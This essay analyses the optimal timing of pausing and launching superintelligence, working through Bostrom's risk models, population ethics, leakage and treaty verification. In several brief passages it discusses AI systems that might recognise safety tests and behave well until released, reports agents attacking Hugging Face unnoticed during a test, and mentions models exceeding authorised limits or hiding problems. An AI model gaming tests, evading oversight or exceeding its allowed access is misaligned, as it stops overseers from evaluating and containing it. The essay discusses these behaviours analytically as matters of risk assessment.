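Computer chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause on training large models. When the pause ended, developers could use all the accumulated improvements, called an overhang, at once. Suppose the computation that a given budget buys doubles every two years. A budget that buys 10²⁴ operations today, the most that MIRI's agreement would allow for a training run, would buy about 10²⁷ after twenty years. A developer might then skip many generations of models, and people would have no experience with them. In the extreme case that Bostrom describes, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can control who builds it.

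The size of the overhang depends on what the pause covers. Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms, so much less would accumulate. Any strict ban would also reduce demand for AI chips, and with it the money for developing better ones. The overhang would be harder to limit in a tool-only period, because companies would keep buying chips and improving algorithms for tool AI, and some of that work would be useful for building superintelligence.

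Cheaper computation also lets more organisations attempt a launch. If ten laboratories can build superintelligence and nine decide it is too dangerous, the most optimistic one determines the risk for everyone. A small team may lack the money for a proper safety group and would be harder for inspectors to notice.

A long pause might also lose knowledge. If companies closed their laboratories, their engineers would take other jobs without writing down much of what they knew about how large models fail. New researchers could study old models, but what they learned might not apply if somebody later found a different way to build superintelligence.

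The α in the launch formula is the net effect of these changes. If research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year but overhang and lost expertise add 3%, α is only 2%. With r0 at 50% and λ at 0.1%, the best wait then rises from 65 to 118 years, and the chance of success falls from 92% to 85%. If these additions exceeded 5%, waiting would increase the transition risk, and humanity would be safer launching at once.

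### A pause once the system exists

In Bostrom's multiphase model, the rate of safety progress changes over time. Before a deployable system exists, researchers can study only its precursors and general theory, so he assumes moderate progress of 5 or 10% a year. Once the system exists, they can test it in closed environments, adjust it directly and use its abilities in their research. He expects a burst of progress that slows as they use up the most promising ideas.

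The first three columns of the table give one of his schedules, which he made up to illustrate the idea. The other two are calculations for a system with a 50% risk on the day it becomes available. The last column gives the yearly hazard above which waiting until the end of the stage is not worthwhile.

| Stage | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Risk at the end | Highest hazard worth bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
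| Very fast progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% | 64% a year |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% | 10% a year |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% | 1.3% a year |
| Very slow progress | no limit | 2% | halves every 34 years | under 0.5% a year |

The argument for stopping late is that waiting reduces the risk more just after the system becomes available than before. In this schedule, 1.3 years of waiting at that point cut the risk from 50% to 26%. The same wait before the system existed, at 5% a year, would have cut the risk only to 47%.

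Most of the best pauses Bostrom calculates are short. In the next table, progress is 5% a year before the system exists, and the initial risk is the risk of launching at the start.

| Time until the system exists | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
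| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Many of these pauses end exactly when a stage does, because the benefit of waiting drops suddenly at that point. They are also short because Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive. If the aim is humanity's survival and λ is 0.1%, the same schedule favours a pause of about 78 years when the initial risk is 50% and the system already exists. So front-loaded progress alone doesn't make a short pause best.

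A short pause could still give humanity the best chance of survival if keeping an unreleased superintelligence were dangerous. Its makers might lose control of it during a test, or a rival might attack to stop them from using it. If these dangers raised the yearly hazard to 2%, the best pause in the same example would again be 1.3 years. The best length for a late pause therefore depends heavily on how well people can contain the system while they study it.

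Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up development. If development would normally take five years and the initial risk is 50%, the best plan in his model is to build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years. The launch then carries a 26% risk, compared with 20% if development had taken the normal five years. At a λ of 0.1%, those five years would have added only about half a percentage point of background risk. Moving "swift to harbor" may therefore benefit people who would otherwise die of old age while making humanity's survival less likely.

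### Letting tests decide the date

In the models so far, people choose a date in advance. Bostrom also considers a policy that responds to safety tests. The new system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work reduces the risk as before, and researchers test the system each time the risk falls by another 20% of its value. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

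In the schedule above, the first test comes after about two months. By then, the average of the seven possible risks has fallen from 50% to 40%. Passing the test lowers the estimate to 24%, because the safer types are more likely to pass, while failing raises it to 64%. These tests help to identify a terrible system, but they can't easily distinguish a system with a 10% risk from one with a 20% risk, since both would usually pass.

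The table gives Bostrom's results for four scenarios, which differ in how long the system takes to build and in the rate of progress during the "slower" stage.

| Scenario | Average pause without tests | Average pause with tests | Launch risk without tests | Launch risk with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System exists now, slower stage 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| System exists now, slower stage 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
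| System in 5 years, slower stage 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| System in 20 years, slower stage 10% | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% |

When the system already exists and the slower stage is better, tests let people launch about two years sooner, at a slightly higher average risk. By Bostrom's measure this is still an improvement, because people can launch early when the tests go well and wait when they don't. In the first scenario, people wait an average of 1.4 years to launch a system that starts at 1% risk and 8.9 years to launch one that starts at 99%.

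The results depend on dangerous systems behaving the same way in tests as they do outside them. A system with the goal of being released might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. If the three most dangerous types always passed, a pass on the first test would raise the estimated risk slightly, to 41%. More tests of the same kind would mostly rule out moderately dangerous systems that don't change their behaviour when tested.

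### The case against stopping late

People can wait until the last stage only if they can recognise it. If developers keep strengthening a system until it is just short of superintelligence, a small improvement could take it further than they meant. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a system's goals may change once it can rewrite itself. If they are right, safety results from the weaker system might stop applying at that point. Pausing before the change would then improve safety less than the schedule assumes, and pausing after it could be too late.

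Containment is another weak point. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the researchers running it didn't know, according to Insider.gr. Those agents were far short of a superintelligence. We can't infer from this incident how often a better-prepared laboratory would lose control, but it makes it hard to assume that a stronger system would stay inside a test environment for 1.3 years. It also gives the other side some support, because researchers learned about this failure by running real systems, and theory alone might have missed it.

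A single company may not have time for the pause. The leading developer can stop until its rivals catch up, but Bostrom says the present lead is only a few months. With his fastest rate of progress, a three-month pause would cut a 50% risk to 37%. To pause for longer, the company would need its rivals to stop too, and by then they would know that superintelligence was possible and almost within reach. An agreement might have been easier to reach and verify several years earlier, before anyone was so close.

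Rodriguez and Cox describe a compromise called Plan A, which would pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts but is not yet superintelligent. The pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. They think alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. This view directly challenges a schedule in which the risk falls by almost a third in 3.6 months.

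In the Plan A scenario, researchers would have very capable systems to study. But the number of AI workers would double once or twice a year, the economy would grow by about 85% in a year, and only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37. A period like that could make α much higher than it is now, but it would be reckless to assume that λ would stay the same.

### Recent evidence about the rate

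OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model is safer than its predecessors, but Bloomberg analyst Michael Deng notes that it may be less transparent, Insider.gr reports. These changes have opposite effects on safety progress. Fewer harmful actions in tests would be a good sign if people could still see how the model reached its decisions. If they couldn't, a better score might mean either that the model had become safer or that it had become better at hiding a problem.

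A cancelled release would be just as hard to interpret. If a company withdrew a new model because the model exceeded its authorised limits in tests, the company would be doing what a test-based policy requires, but the failure wouldn't show whether transition risk was rising or falling. The new model might be harder to control than older ones, or the tests might have become better at finding a problem the older models also had.

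The expert surveys do not give a reliable estimate of α. Portfolio reports that between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the median expected date for AI that outperforms humans at every task moved from 2047 to 2042. If researchers raised their estimates of the danger only because they expected five fewer years of preparation, α can be calculated from the increase. The median estimate doubled, which gives an α of 14% a year, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, which gives 2.4%. The assumption behind both figures is also doubtful, because respondents may simply have become more worried about AI.

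Measuring how waiting changes the risk would require knowing the risk of the same launch at two different dates. Researchers can count how often today's models disobey instructions, but they change both the models and the tests between counts. Even if a company halved its models' rate of disobedience every year, the risk from superintelligence might not halve, because a system that nearly always obeys could still disobey on the one occasion when doing so would give it lasting control. Researchers could learn about α from these counts only if they knew how small failures in weak systems relate to a catastrophe in a much stronger one, and no superintelligence yet exists on which to check that relation.

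Even a reliable figure for the past year might not apply to the next. Ten thousand people who can study the strongest models should achieve more in a year than a hundred people working on old ones, so α depends on the kind of pause as well as its length. A government that plans to wait twenty years would have to estimate how much safety research its own restrictions would allow.

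## Whose survival counts: people alive now or humanity's future

The state risk of waiting depends on whose survival counts. On the impersonal view, which includes people who may exist in the future, the state risk is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, perhaps 0.1%. On the person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, it also includes every ordinary death, because a fatal heart attack is as much a loss as a death in a nuclear war. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper and puts this risk at 2.5% a year. A risk 25 times as large leads to a much earlier launch.

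In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day. On the impersonal view, human extinction is very different from everyone alive today eventually dying of such causes, because people who die of old age can leave descendants and a civilisation.

### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

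Bostrom's simplest model compares two life expectancies. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with superintelligence, new medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

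Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence now kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, which is the earlier cut-off, 1 − μ/λ, applied to individual deaths.

The result depends mainly on whether superintelligence could stop ageing. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, Bostrom finds that the cut-off would fall to 33%. But even a modest chance of a cure would make the cut-off much higher. If success had a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise brought 60, the average would be 194 years and the cut-off 79%.

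The 97% figure comes from comparing a launch today with no launch ever, and it is not Bostrom's recommendation. Most people who worry about the risk would prefer a third option, waiting until the launch is safer.

### Two hazards in the same formula

The launch threshold derived earlier was (λ − μ)/(λ + α). To apply it to existing people, we replace λ with their annual death rate before launch, 2.5%, and μ with their annual death rate after a successful launch, 0.07%. The table compares calculated results for the two views, assuming a transition risk of 50% today and safety progress of 10% a year. The last two rows show how good each launch date is under both views.

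| | Counting only existential catastrophe | Counting every death |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard while waiting | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Yearly hazard after success | close to 0 | 0.07% |
| Best wait | 39 years | 9 years |
| Risk at launch | 1% | 19% |
| Humanity's chance of success | 95% | 80% |
| Average person's expected remaining years | 545 | 899 |

Launching after nine years rather than 39 lowers humanity's chance of success by 15 percentage points. Waiting the full 39 years reduces the average living person's expected life by about 350 years, mainly because more than 60% of the people alive today would die before the launch. The two sides can therefore agree on r0, α and the danger of nuclear war and still recommend dates thirty years apart.

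The gap between the two views depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If research halved the risk every year, the best wait would be about four years on the person-affecting view and about eight on the impersonal view. If it cut the risk by only 1% a year, the best choice would be to launch at once on the person-affecting view and to wait 170 years on the impersonal view.

High estimates of the danger don't close the gap either. With progress of 10% a year and an initial risk of 99%, Bostrom's model gives a wait of 15.9 years, while counting only existential catastrophe gives 46. If safety research achieved nothing, his model would launch immediately at a 95% risk and refuse only at 99%. (One entry in his table looks like a slip. For an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.)

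The 2.5% death rate is too high for the next decade or two. It would give the right average of 40 remaining years if people died at the same rate at every age, but most people alive today are fairly young, and most deaths come late in life. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age. If it reached 1.1% within two decades, the best wait would be about 17 years and the risk at launch would be 9%. The person-affecting view would still favour an earlier launch than the impersonal one, but the nine-year figure depends a good deal on the assumption of a constant death rate.

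### Impatience, better lives and caution

In the surgery analogy, the patient's decision depends on his odds of survival, how much he cares about the distant future, how much better he would feel after the operation, and how willing he is to gamble. Bostrom adds the last three considerations one at a time. The table gives his results for an initial risk of 50%, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

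| Assumption added | Wait if progress is 10% a year | Wait if progress is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | launch at once |
| People discount the future at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | launch at once |
| People are averse to risk | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting at 3% means that a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year a person has to wait for it. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 present years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This reduces the value of success from 35 times that of ordinary life to less than twice, and it lowers the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people caring as much about their lives in the year 3000 as about next year.

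Discounting can instead shorten the wait if life after success would also be much better, because impatient people dislike waiting for something good. In Bostrom's tables, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years when only length of life matters, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years when life after success is twice as good.

Assuming an even better life after superintelligence has a limited effect on how long to wait. At a 3% discount rate, a life ten times as good gives a wait of 4.1 years, and by his formula even an infinitely good life gives about 3.6 years. People who expect such a life have a strong reason to make sure they survive to enjoy it, so they would still accept a short delay to make the launch safer.

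To model risk aversion, Bostrom uses a standard function in which the value of a lifespan grows more slowly than its length. He makes value proportional to the number of years raised to the power 0.74, which is the middle of a range from studies in health economics. Ignoring discounting, a life 35 times as long is then about 14 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences and 40 years left would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and 80 more years, but would accept one between immediate death and more than 102 years.

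Many people would probably refuse that bet too. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström guesses, without citing a survey, that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, either these people think a life of many centuries would be barely 1% better than an ordinary one, or they care about something the model leaves out. The second explanation seems more likely, because a failed launch would also kill their children and end human history.

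### The old and the young

The best launch date for the average person can be a bad one for most individuals. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, an 80-year-old with an assumed 6% chance of dying each year would want to launch in about three years, at a risk of 37%. A 20-year-old whose yearly chance of dying is assumed to rise to 0.4% by her late forties would want to wait about 28 years, until the risk was 3%. Even if she considers only her own interests, her best date is closer to the impersonal view's 39 years than to the 80-year-old's three.

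Bostrom points out that poverty has a similar effect to age. People whose lives are bad have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

Many philosophers hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. This view, prioritarianism, gives extra weight to the poor and the sick, and so favours an earlier launch. Whether it also gives extra weight to the old depends on how we decide who is badly off. If having few years left makes someone badly off, the old count for more, which favours an earlier launch. If having already lived a long time makes someone better off, the young count for more, which favours a later one.

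Bostrom rejects that second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a therapy, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to say the 10-year-old has a stronger claim merely because he has lived fewer years so far.

Bostrom also considers the idea that years after about seventy add little to a life. Accepting it would favor a considerably later launch, since the old would gain little from success and the young could lose decades from failure. He thinks the idea seems plausible mainly because old age now brings pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of their next year they would trade for excellent health. Over two-thirds would sacrifice no more than a month. Most of them therefore put a high value on staying alive, even in poor health.

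Better medicine would make everyone's position more like that of the young. If treatments developed without superintelligence cut the average death rate to 0.5% a year, the best wait in the earlier example would rise from 9 to 25 years. If they cut it to 0.07%, existing people would have no reason to launch for the sake of their own survival. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer delay, and that people could start waiting as soon as they could foresee the treatment. But he does not estimate how likely such a treatment is, as a reader on the discussion site LessWrong complained. For someone aged 30, that probability may matter as much as the rate of safety progress.

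The difference between generations could also prevent a launch altogether. Bostrom imagines that the people in charge are never very old or very sick, so they always prefer to wait a few decades. By then, a new group with the same preference has replaced them. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, and worries about it mainly if one government or an international body controls the date.

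### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes one of the best-known arguments for patience. It takes the impersonal view, and he now describes it as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. This is because the future at stake is so long. Suppose success would lead to a civilisation lasting 100 million years. Launching a thousand years later would lose 0.001% of that time, while cutting the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point would save a thousand times as much.

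But a delay also adds background risk. If that risk is 0.1% a year, raising the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 81% would justify waiting at most about 12 years. At 0.001% a year, close to the upper bound on natural risk, the limit would be about 1,200 years. The value of the centuries lost to waiting has almost no effect on this limit. On the impersonal view, then, the case for a very long delay depends on first making the world very safe.

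Bostrom's work on the value of the future can make present lives seem almost irrelevant. Häggström recalls a 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies that the future is worth at least 10 million billion lives. The deaths of all 8 billion people now alive, if others replaced them, would then matter less than a 0.0001 percentage point rise in existential risk. One LessWrong commenter rejects any moral theory with this result and argues that people who slow AI down would share responsibility for the deaths of patients it could have cured.

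The 2026 paper does not say how to weigh the two views. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis to future work, and admits in the preface to the LessWrong version that this work "might never get done". When commenters challenged him, he replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He sees it as one possible part of a better theory, or as one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which rival moral theories have seats in proportion to their plausibility.

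Giving the future even a small share of the weight changes the answer considerably. One reader suggested assuming that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. In the earlier example, this means accepting about 809 expected years instead of 899. The launch could then wait 20 years instead of 9, and its risk would fall from 19% to 7%. Humanity's chance of success would rise from 80% to 91%, most of the way to the 95% achievable under the impersonal view. The first years of extra waiting reduce existing people's life expectancy only slightly because, near the date that is best for them, the greater safety of the launch almost makes up for the deaths that occur before it.

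### Growth and longer lives

Economists have studied a related choice, in which AI makes people richer but might kill them. In Bostrom's summary of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines a planner who wants to maximise total wellbeing and must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth. The AI carries the same risk of extinction each year it runs. The danger in Binder's model comes from a single launch, but Jones's is a state risk that comes from having the AI, and the planner can end it by switching the AI off.

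The best running time depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling everyone's income makes each year of life 20% better. A planner would accept a risk of up to about 17% for this, since 83% of 1.2 is 1. If a second doubling makes life only 5% better, the planner would accept a risk of less than 5% for it. A rich society therefore has good reason to stop sooner than a poor one.

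Longer lives are a much stronger reason to take the risk, because people can only enjoy so much extra consumption in a year, but another year gives them more time to enjoy it. If the AI also doubled life expectancy, the first planner would accept a risk of up to 58%. Bostrom reports that Jones also finds that the tolerable risk rises greatly once AI can reduce mortality.

Tom Houlden's 2024 post on the EA Forum summarises Jones's paper for non-economists and extends it in two ways. First, it adds growth without AI. If people will become rich anyway, AI only brings the wealth sooner, so there is less reason to risk extinction for it. Second, it assumes that a pause or spending on safety can reduce the danger, which gives the planner a reason to wait before running the AI at all. The problem then resembles choosing a launch date, with α as the return on waiting.

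### Objections to counting only existing lives

Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom's LessWrong post, objects that existing people care about more than how long and how well they themselves live. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. An analysis of their interests should include these wishes, even if it ignores people who don't exist yet.

Bostrom replies that he did consider concern for others. An old person might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but a young person might want an earlier one to save a grandparent, and he expects these effects to roughly cancel out. Häggström answers that this covers only people alive now, and that no opposing concern offsets his own concern for future generations. Bostrom accepts that a wish for the world not to end would need the impersonal analysis he set aside, so the critics are right that the model omits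 this.

They disagree more about how strong the wish is. One commenter notes that people are having fewer children and that politicians mostly argue about the present. He also cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked straightforwardly about human extinction did not judge it to be uniquely bad. Another points to rules on nuclear waste made with the coming centuries in mind. Bostrom answers that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones, and often leave them with debts. But people can care less about future people and still care whether there are any. If people would give up even a tenth of their expected lifespan to protect the future, the best date is a decade later.

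The same critic argues that the model would have been a terrible guide for earlier generations, since under it they should have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality. This is only partly fair, because with 40 years to lose and 1,400 to gain, the model rules out any gamble with less than a 3% chance of success, including most of the elixirs in history. But under the model, a medieval king should have accepted a 5% chance for all his subjects, and nobody alive today would be grateful to him for taking it.

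A further objection draws on Bostrom's footnote saying that the 97% can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97% of people would then be acceptable under the model if it gave the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years. Most people would call this mass murder, but for anyone who cares at all about the future, it is better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, since the survivors could rebuild.

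Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable. It ignores how benefits are distributed, and killing some people to benefit others may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even when the expected results are the same. These are good reasons to reject the commenter's bargain, but they also make the original figure harder to use as a guide, because a launch would also be a deliberate decision and would expose people to a risk they had never agreed to.

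Other readers complained that the model treats death as the worst outcome. A superintelligence that obeyed a cruel ruler could keep people alive in misery. If one failure in ten led to 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good, the cut-off would fall from 97% to 88%. Bostrom mentions that a misaligned superintelligence might instead leave some people alive and well, which would raise the tolerable chance of misalignment.

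Häggström's strongest complaint is about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also calls the paper's statement that it adopts only one moral perspective a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless advice while policymakers act on it.

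Bostrom had answered Kulveit's similar complaint that the surgery analogy left the decision to a planner instead of the patient. He replied that a patient normally makes the final decision, and working out the odds can help whoever has to choose. He also conceded that people might misuse the paper in the way Kulveit feared. The paper says that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

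That defence works for the calculations but not for the surgery analogy. A patient who chooses surgery risks his own life, and other patients can refuse it. Nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence, so an 80-year-old who voted for it would also be imposing the risk on a 20-year-old who wanted to wait another 25 years.

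## When a long tool-only period lowers or raises total risk

A long tool-only period could be a mistake even if everyone complied. If only superintelligence can end the background hazard, and waiting reduces the transition risk by too little to offset the hazard that accumulates in the meantime, then a century of careful deliberation makes an existential catastrophe more likely than launching today would.

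Advocates of delay can answer that the world could become safe by other means, but their case doesn't depend on this. Even if the hazard stays just as high for a century, a large enough fall in transition risk can justify the exposure.

### Making the world safe first

In passages of *The Precipice* collected in the EA Forum post *What is existential security*, Ord says humanity should first reach existential security, then hold the long reflection, and only then set about achieving its potential. He told Andy Fitch in an interview that the reflection "could last for centuries", and that nobody would have to rush once the world was secure.

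The order matters because centuries of reflection at today's hazard rate would carry a large total risk. Ord's estimates imply a hazard rate λ of about 0.09% a year, which over five centuries gives a 36% risk of existential catastrophe. To keep that risk to 5%, humanity would first have to cut λ to about 0.01% a year, a ninefold reduction.

Ord divides the work of reaching security into dealing with immediate dangers, which he compares to fighting the latest fire, and changing institutions so that fire never again poses a serious threat. The second part is necessary because the risk of existential catastrophe has to keep falling. If it started at 1% per century and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be just over 90%.

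He thinks such a steady decline may be easier than it sounds. An institution that manages dangerous technologies well would reduce the risk in many later centuries, so each generation wouldn't have to work harder than the last. Humanity might also run out of dangerous things to invent, but that possibility is little reassurance about the first century of a tool-only period, when tool AI would presumably help people invent things faster.

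Known reforms fall well short of a ninefold cut. Ord told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century. Perfect protection against engineered pandemics would lower his λ from 0.09% to about 0.06%. Most of the remaining risk comes from dangers nobody has identified or that don't exist yet, so governments would have to act before the first disaster to reduce it. Ord suggests giving future generations official representatives, perhaps with seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords. This might make governments more patient, but it seems unlikely to do much about an unknown weapon.

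Security may therefore be hard to reach without the help that Bostrom expects from a superintelligence. MIRI, which wants a long halt, argues that some technologies that AI enables or speeds up, perhaps including biological weapons, will be cheap to use and infeasible to defend against. It gives this as a reason why the world can't simply keep building stronger AI and adapt. But existing AI and cheaper biotechnology might be enough to produce such a weapon during a halt, in which case defensive technology would not bring λ close to zero.

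Reaching security could also undermine the reflection that was supposed to follow it. A government that watched everyone closely enough to stop any individual from making a plague could also stop people from criticising it. Ord acknowledged to Fitch that institutions determined never to fail even once might protect too much, and so diminish humanity's potential in another way. The chance that such surveillance leads to permanent tyranny should be counted in λ.

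The argument against waiting would need only the premise that nothing except superintelligence could reduce the background hazard much during the wait. This is a weaker claim than that only superintelligence can end the hazard. In the next table, λ starts at 0.1% a year and follows hypothetical paths.

| Path of λ | Risk over the first century | Risk over all later time without a launch |
|---|---|---|
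| Falls by 2% of its value each year | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Stays constant | 9.5% | certain |
| Rises by 2% of its value each year | 27% | certain |

On the falling path, launching at the end of the century with a 5% risk would be more dangerous than never launching. Waiting a century on the rising path is justified only if transition risk falls by a very large amount.

### The break-even test

By the earlier formula for the chance of success, launching after T years is better than launching today if:

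e^(−λT) (1 − r(T)) > 1 − r0

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives the break-even test:

λT < ln[(1 − r(T))/(1 − r0)]

The table applies the test to a wait of a century. The transition risks are illustrative.

| Transition risk today | Transition risk after a century | Highest λ at which the century lowers total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.05% a year |
| 20% | 5% | 0.17% |
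| 50% | 45% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.64% |
| 90% | 50% | 1.6% |

With Ord's λ of 0.09%, waiting a century to halve the transition risk from 10% to 5% would raise total risk. The wait would be worth it if it took less than 60 years. Waiting a century to cut the transition risk from 50% to 5% would be worth it even if λ were seven times as high as Ord's figures imply. So people who think superintelligence is very dangerous can favour a long wait without believing that the world will become safer, provided they think research will reduce the danger from superintelligence.

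With the superforecasters' estimate of λ, about 0.008% excluding AI, every century-long tool-only period in the table would be worthwhile. None would be if λ included ordinary deaths, which Bostrom counts, at 2.5% a year.

A century-long tool-only period can pass this test and still be much too long, because the test compares it only with launching today. Suppose λ is 0.2% a year and the transition risk falls from 50% to 10% in the first fifty years, then to 5% in the next fifty. The whole century passes easily, but the second fifty years raise total risk, because they would lower it only if λ were below about 0.11% a year. Anyone who proposes a long period should therefore also apply the test to each later part of it, replacing r0 with the transition risk at the start of that part.

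### When someone breaks the restriction

The break-even test assumes that nobody launches superintelligence during the wait, but a secret government project or a company in a country that never signed the treaty might. Leakage, written κ, is the yearly chance that someone builds superintelligence in breach of a restriction, and q is the chance that such a launch ends in existential catastrophe.

A planned wait of T years can then end in three ways. A catastrophe from some other cause may strike, someone may launch illicitly, or humanity may reach the planned date. The chance of reaching the planned date is e^(−(λ+κ)T), and the launch on that date succeeds with probability 1 − r(T). If the wait ends early, the chance that an illicit launch ended it is κ/(λ + κ), and such a launch succeeds with probability 1 − q. The total chance of success is:

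P = e^(−(λ+κ)T) (1 − r(T)) + [κ/(λ + κ)] (1 − e^(−(λ+κ)T)) (1 − q)

Suppose the wait is 50 years, λ is 0.1%, the final transition risk is 5%, leakage is 2% a year, and an illicit launch carries a 50% risk. Humanity then has a 35% chance of reaching the planned date and a 62% chance that somebody launches illicitly first. The overall chance of success is about 64%, compared with 90% if nobody could break the restriction. Waiting is still better than launching today at a 50% risk, but it is worse than launching today at a 30% risk unless leakage falls below about 1.35% a year.

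The next table varies the leakage and the danger of an illicit launch, and keeps the other assumptions.

| Leakage κ | Success if q = 20% | Success if q = 50% | Success if q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5% a year | 88% | 81% | 73% |
| 2% a year | 83% | 64% | 39% |
| 5% a year | 80% | 53% | 16% |

Frequent leaks do little harm if illicit launches are fairly safe. But a secret project would have few outside reviewers and good reason to hurry before inspectors found it. If illicit launches carry a 90% risk, a leakage of 2% makes the 50-year period worse than launching today at a 50% risk. However, the people running a secret project also want to survive, and they could use published safety research. If that made their launch no riskier than a legal one on the same day, the leak's only effect would be to bring the launch forward.

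Leakage also changes the best date for a legal launch. One more year of waiting reduces the transition risk by αr. It also brings a chance λ of losing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − r, and a chance κ that a launch with risk q replaces one with risk r. Waiting therefore helps if:

αr > λ(1 − r) + κ(q − r)

Solving for r gives a launch threshold of (λ + κq)/(λ + κ + α). With α at 10%, λ at 0.1% and a 50% risk today, humanity should wait 39 years without leakage. Leakage of 2%, with q at 50%, raises the threshold from 1% to 9% and shortens the best wait to 17 years. With that leakage, waiting 17 years gives a 78% chance of success, compared with 70% for waiting 39. So if governments can't stop the leakage, they should usually plan a shorter restriction.

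### Why leakage may grow

Assuming a constant κ probably makes a long restriction look safer than it is. MIRI's draft agreement cites a historical trend in which better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability threefold each year. If the trend continued, training that now takes 10²⁴ operations, the agreement's upper limit, would take fewer than 10²² in just over four years, below the level that inspectors monitor. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but MIRI points out that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. It doubts that anyone could monitor those, and thinks it would be wrong to try.

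A restriction can become far weaker in later decades if a small leakage grows. If κ started at 0.5% a year and doubled every decade, the chance of an illicit launch would be about 19% over twenty years and 89% over fifty (leaving out other catastrophes). If κ stayed at 0.5%, the fifty-year chance would be 22%.

For this reason MIRI wants to restrict research as well as computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which uses MIRI's draft as its example, explains that if only computing power were controlled, AI would still advance through better data and algorithms. Research is harder to monitor than a data centre, because two people can discuss an algorithm on a walk, while thousands of specialised chips need a building and a lot of electricity. But researchers usually need computing power to test an idea, and MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands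 of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview many of them and offer protection to whistleblowers.

A tool-only period is harder to enforce than a complete halt to AI research, because some work on tool AI would also help someone build superintelligence. MIRI would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods in medium-sized training runs. An unfamiliar algorithm in such a run would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

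### What inspectors could verify

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how governments could locate AI chips, check that a known group of chips is not running a large training job, and confirm that a model's test results are genuine. It assumes that governments strongly want an agreement, which is reasonable for a study of inspection but leaves open how likely they are to cooperate.

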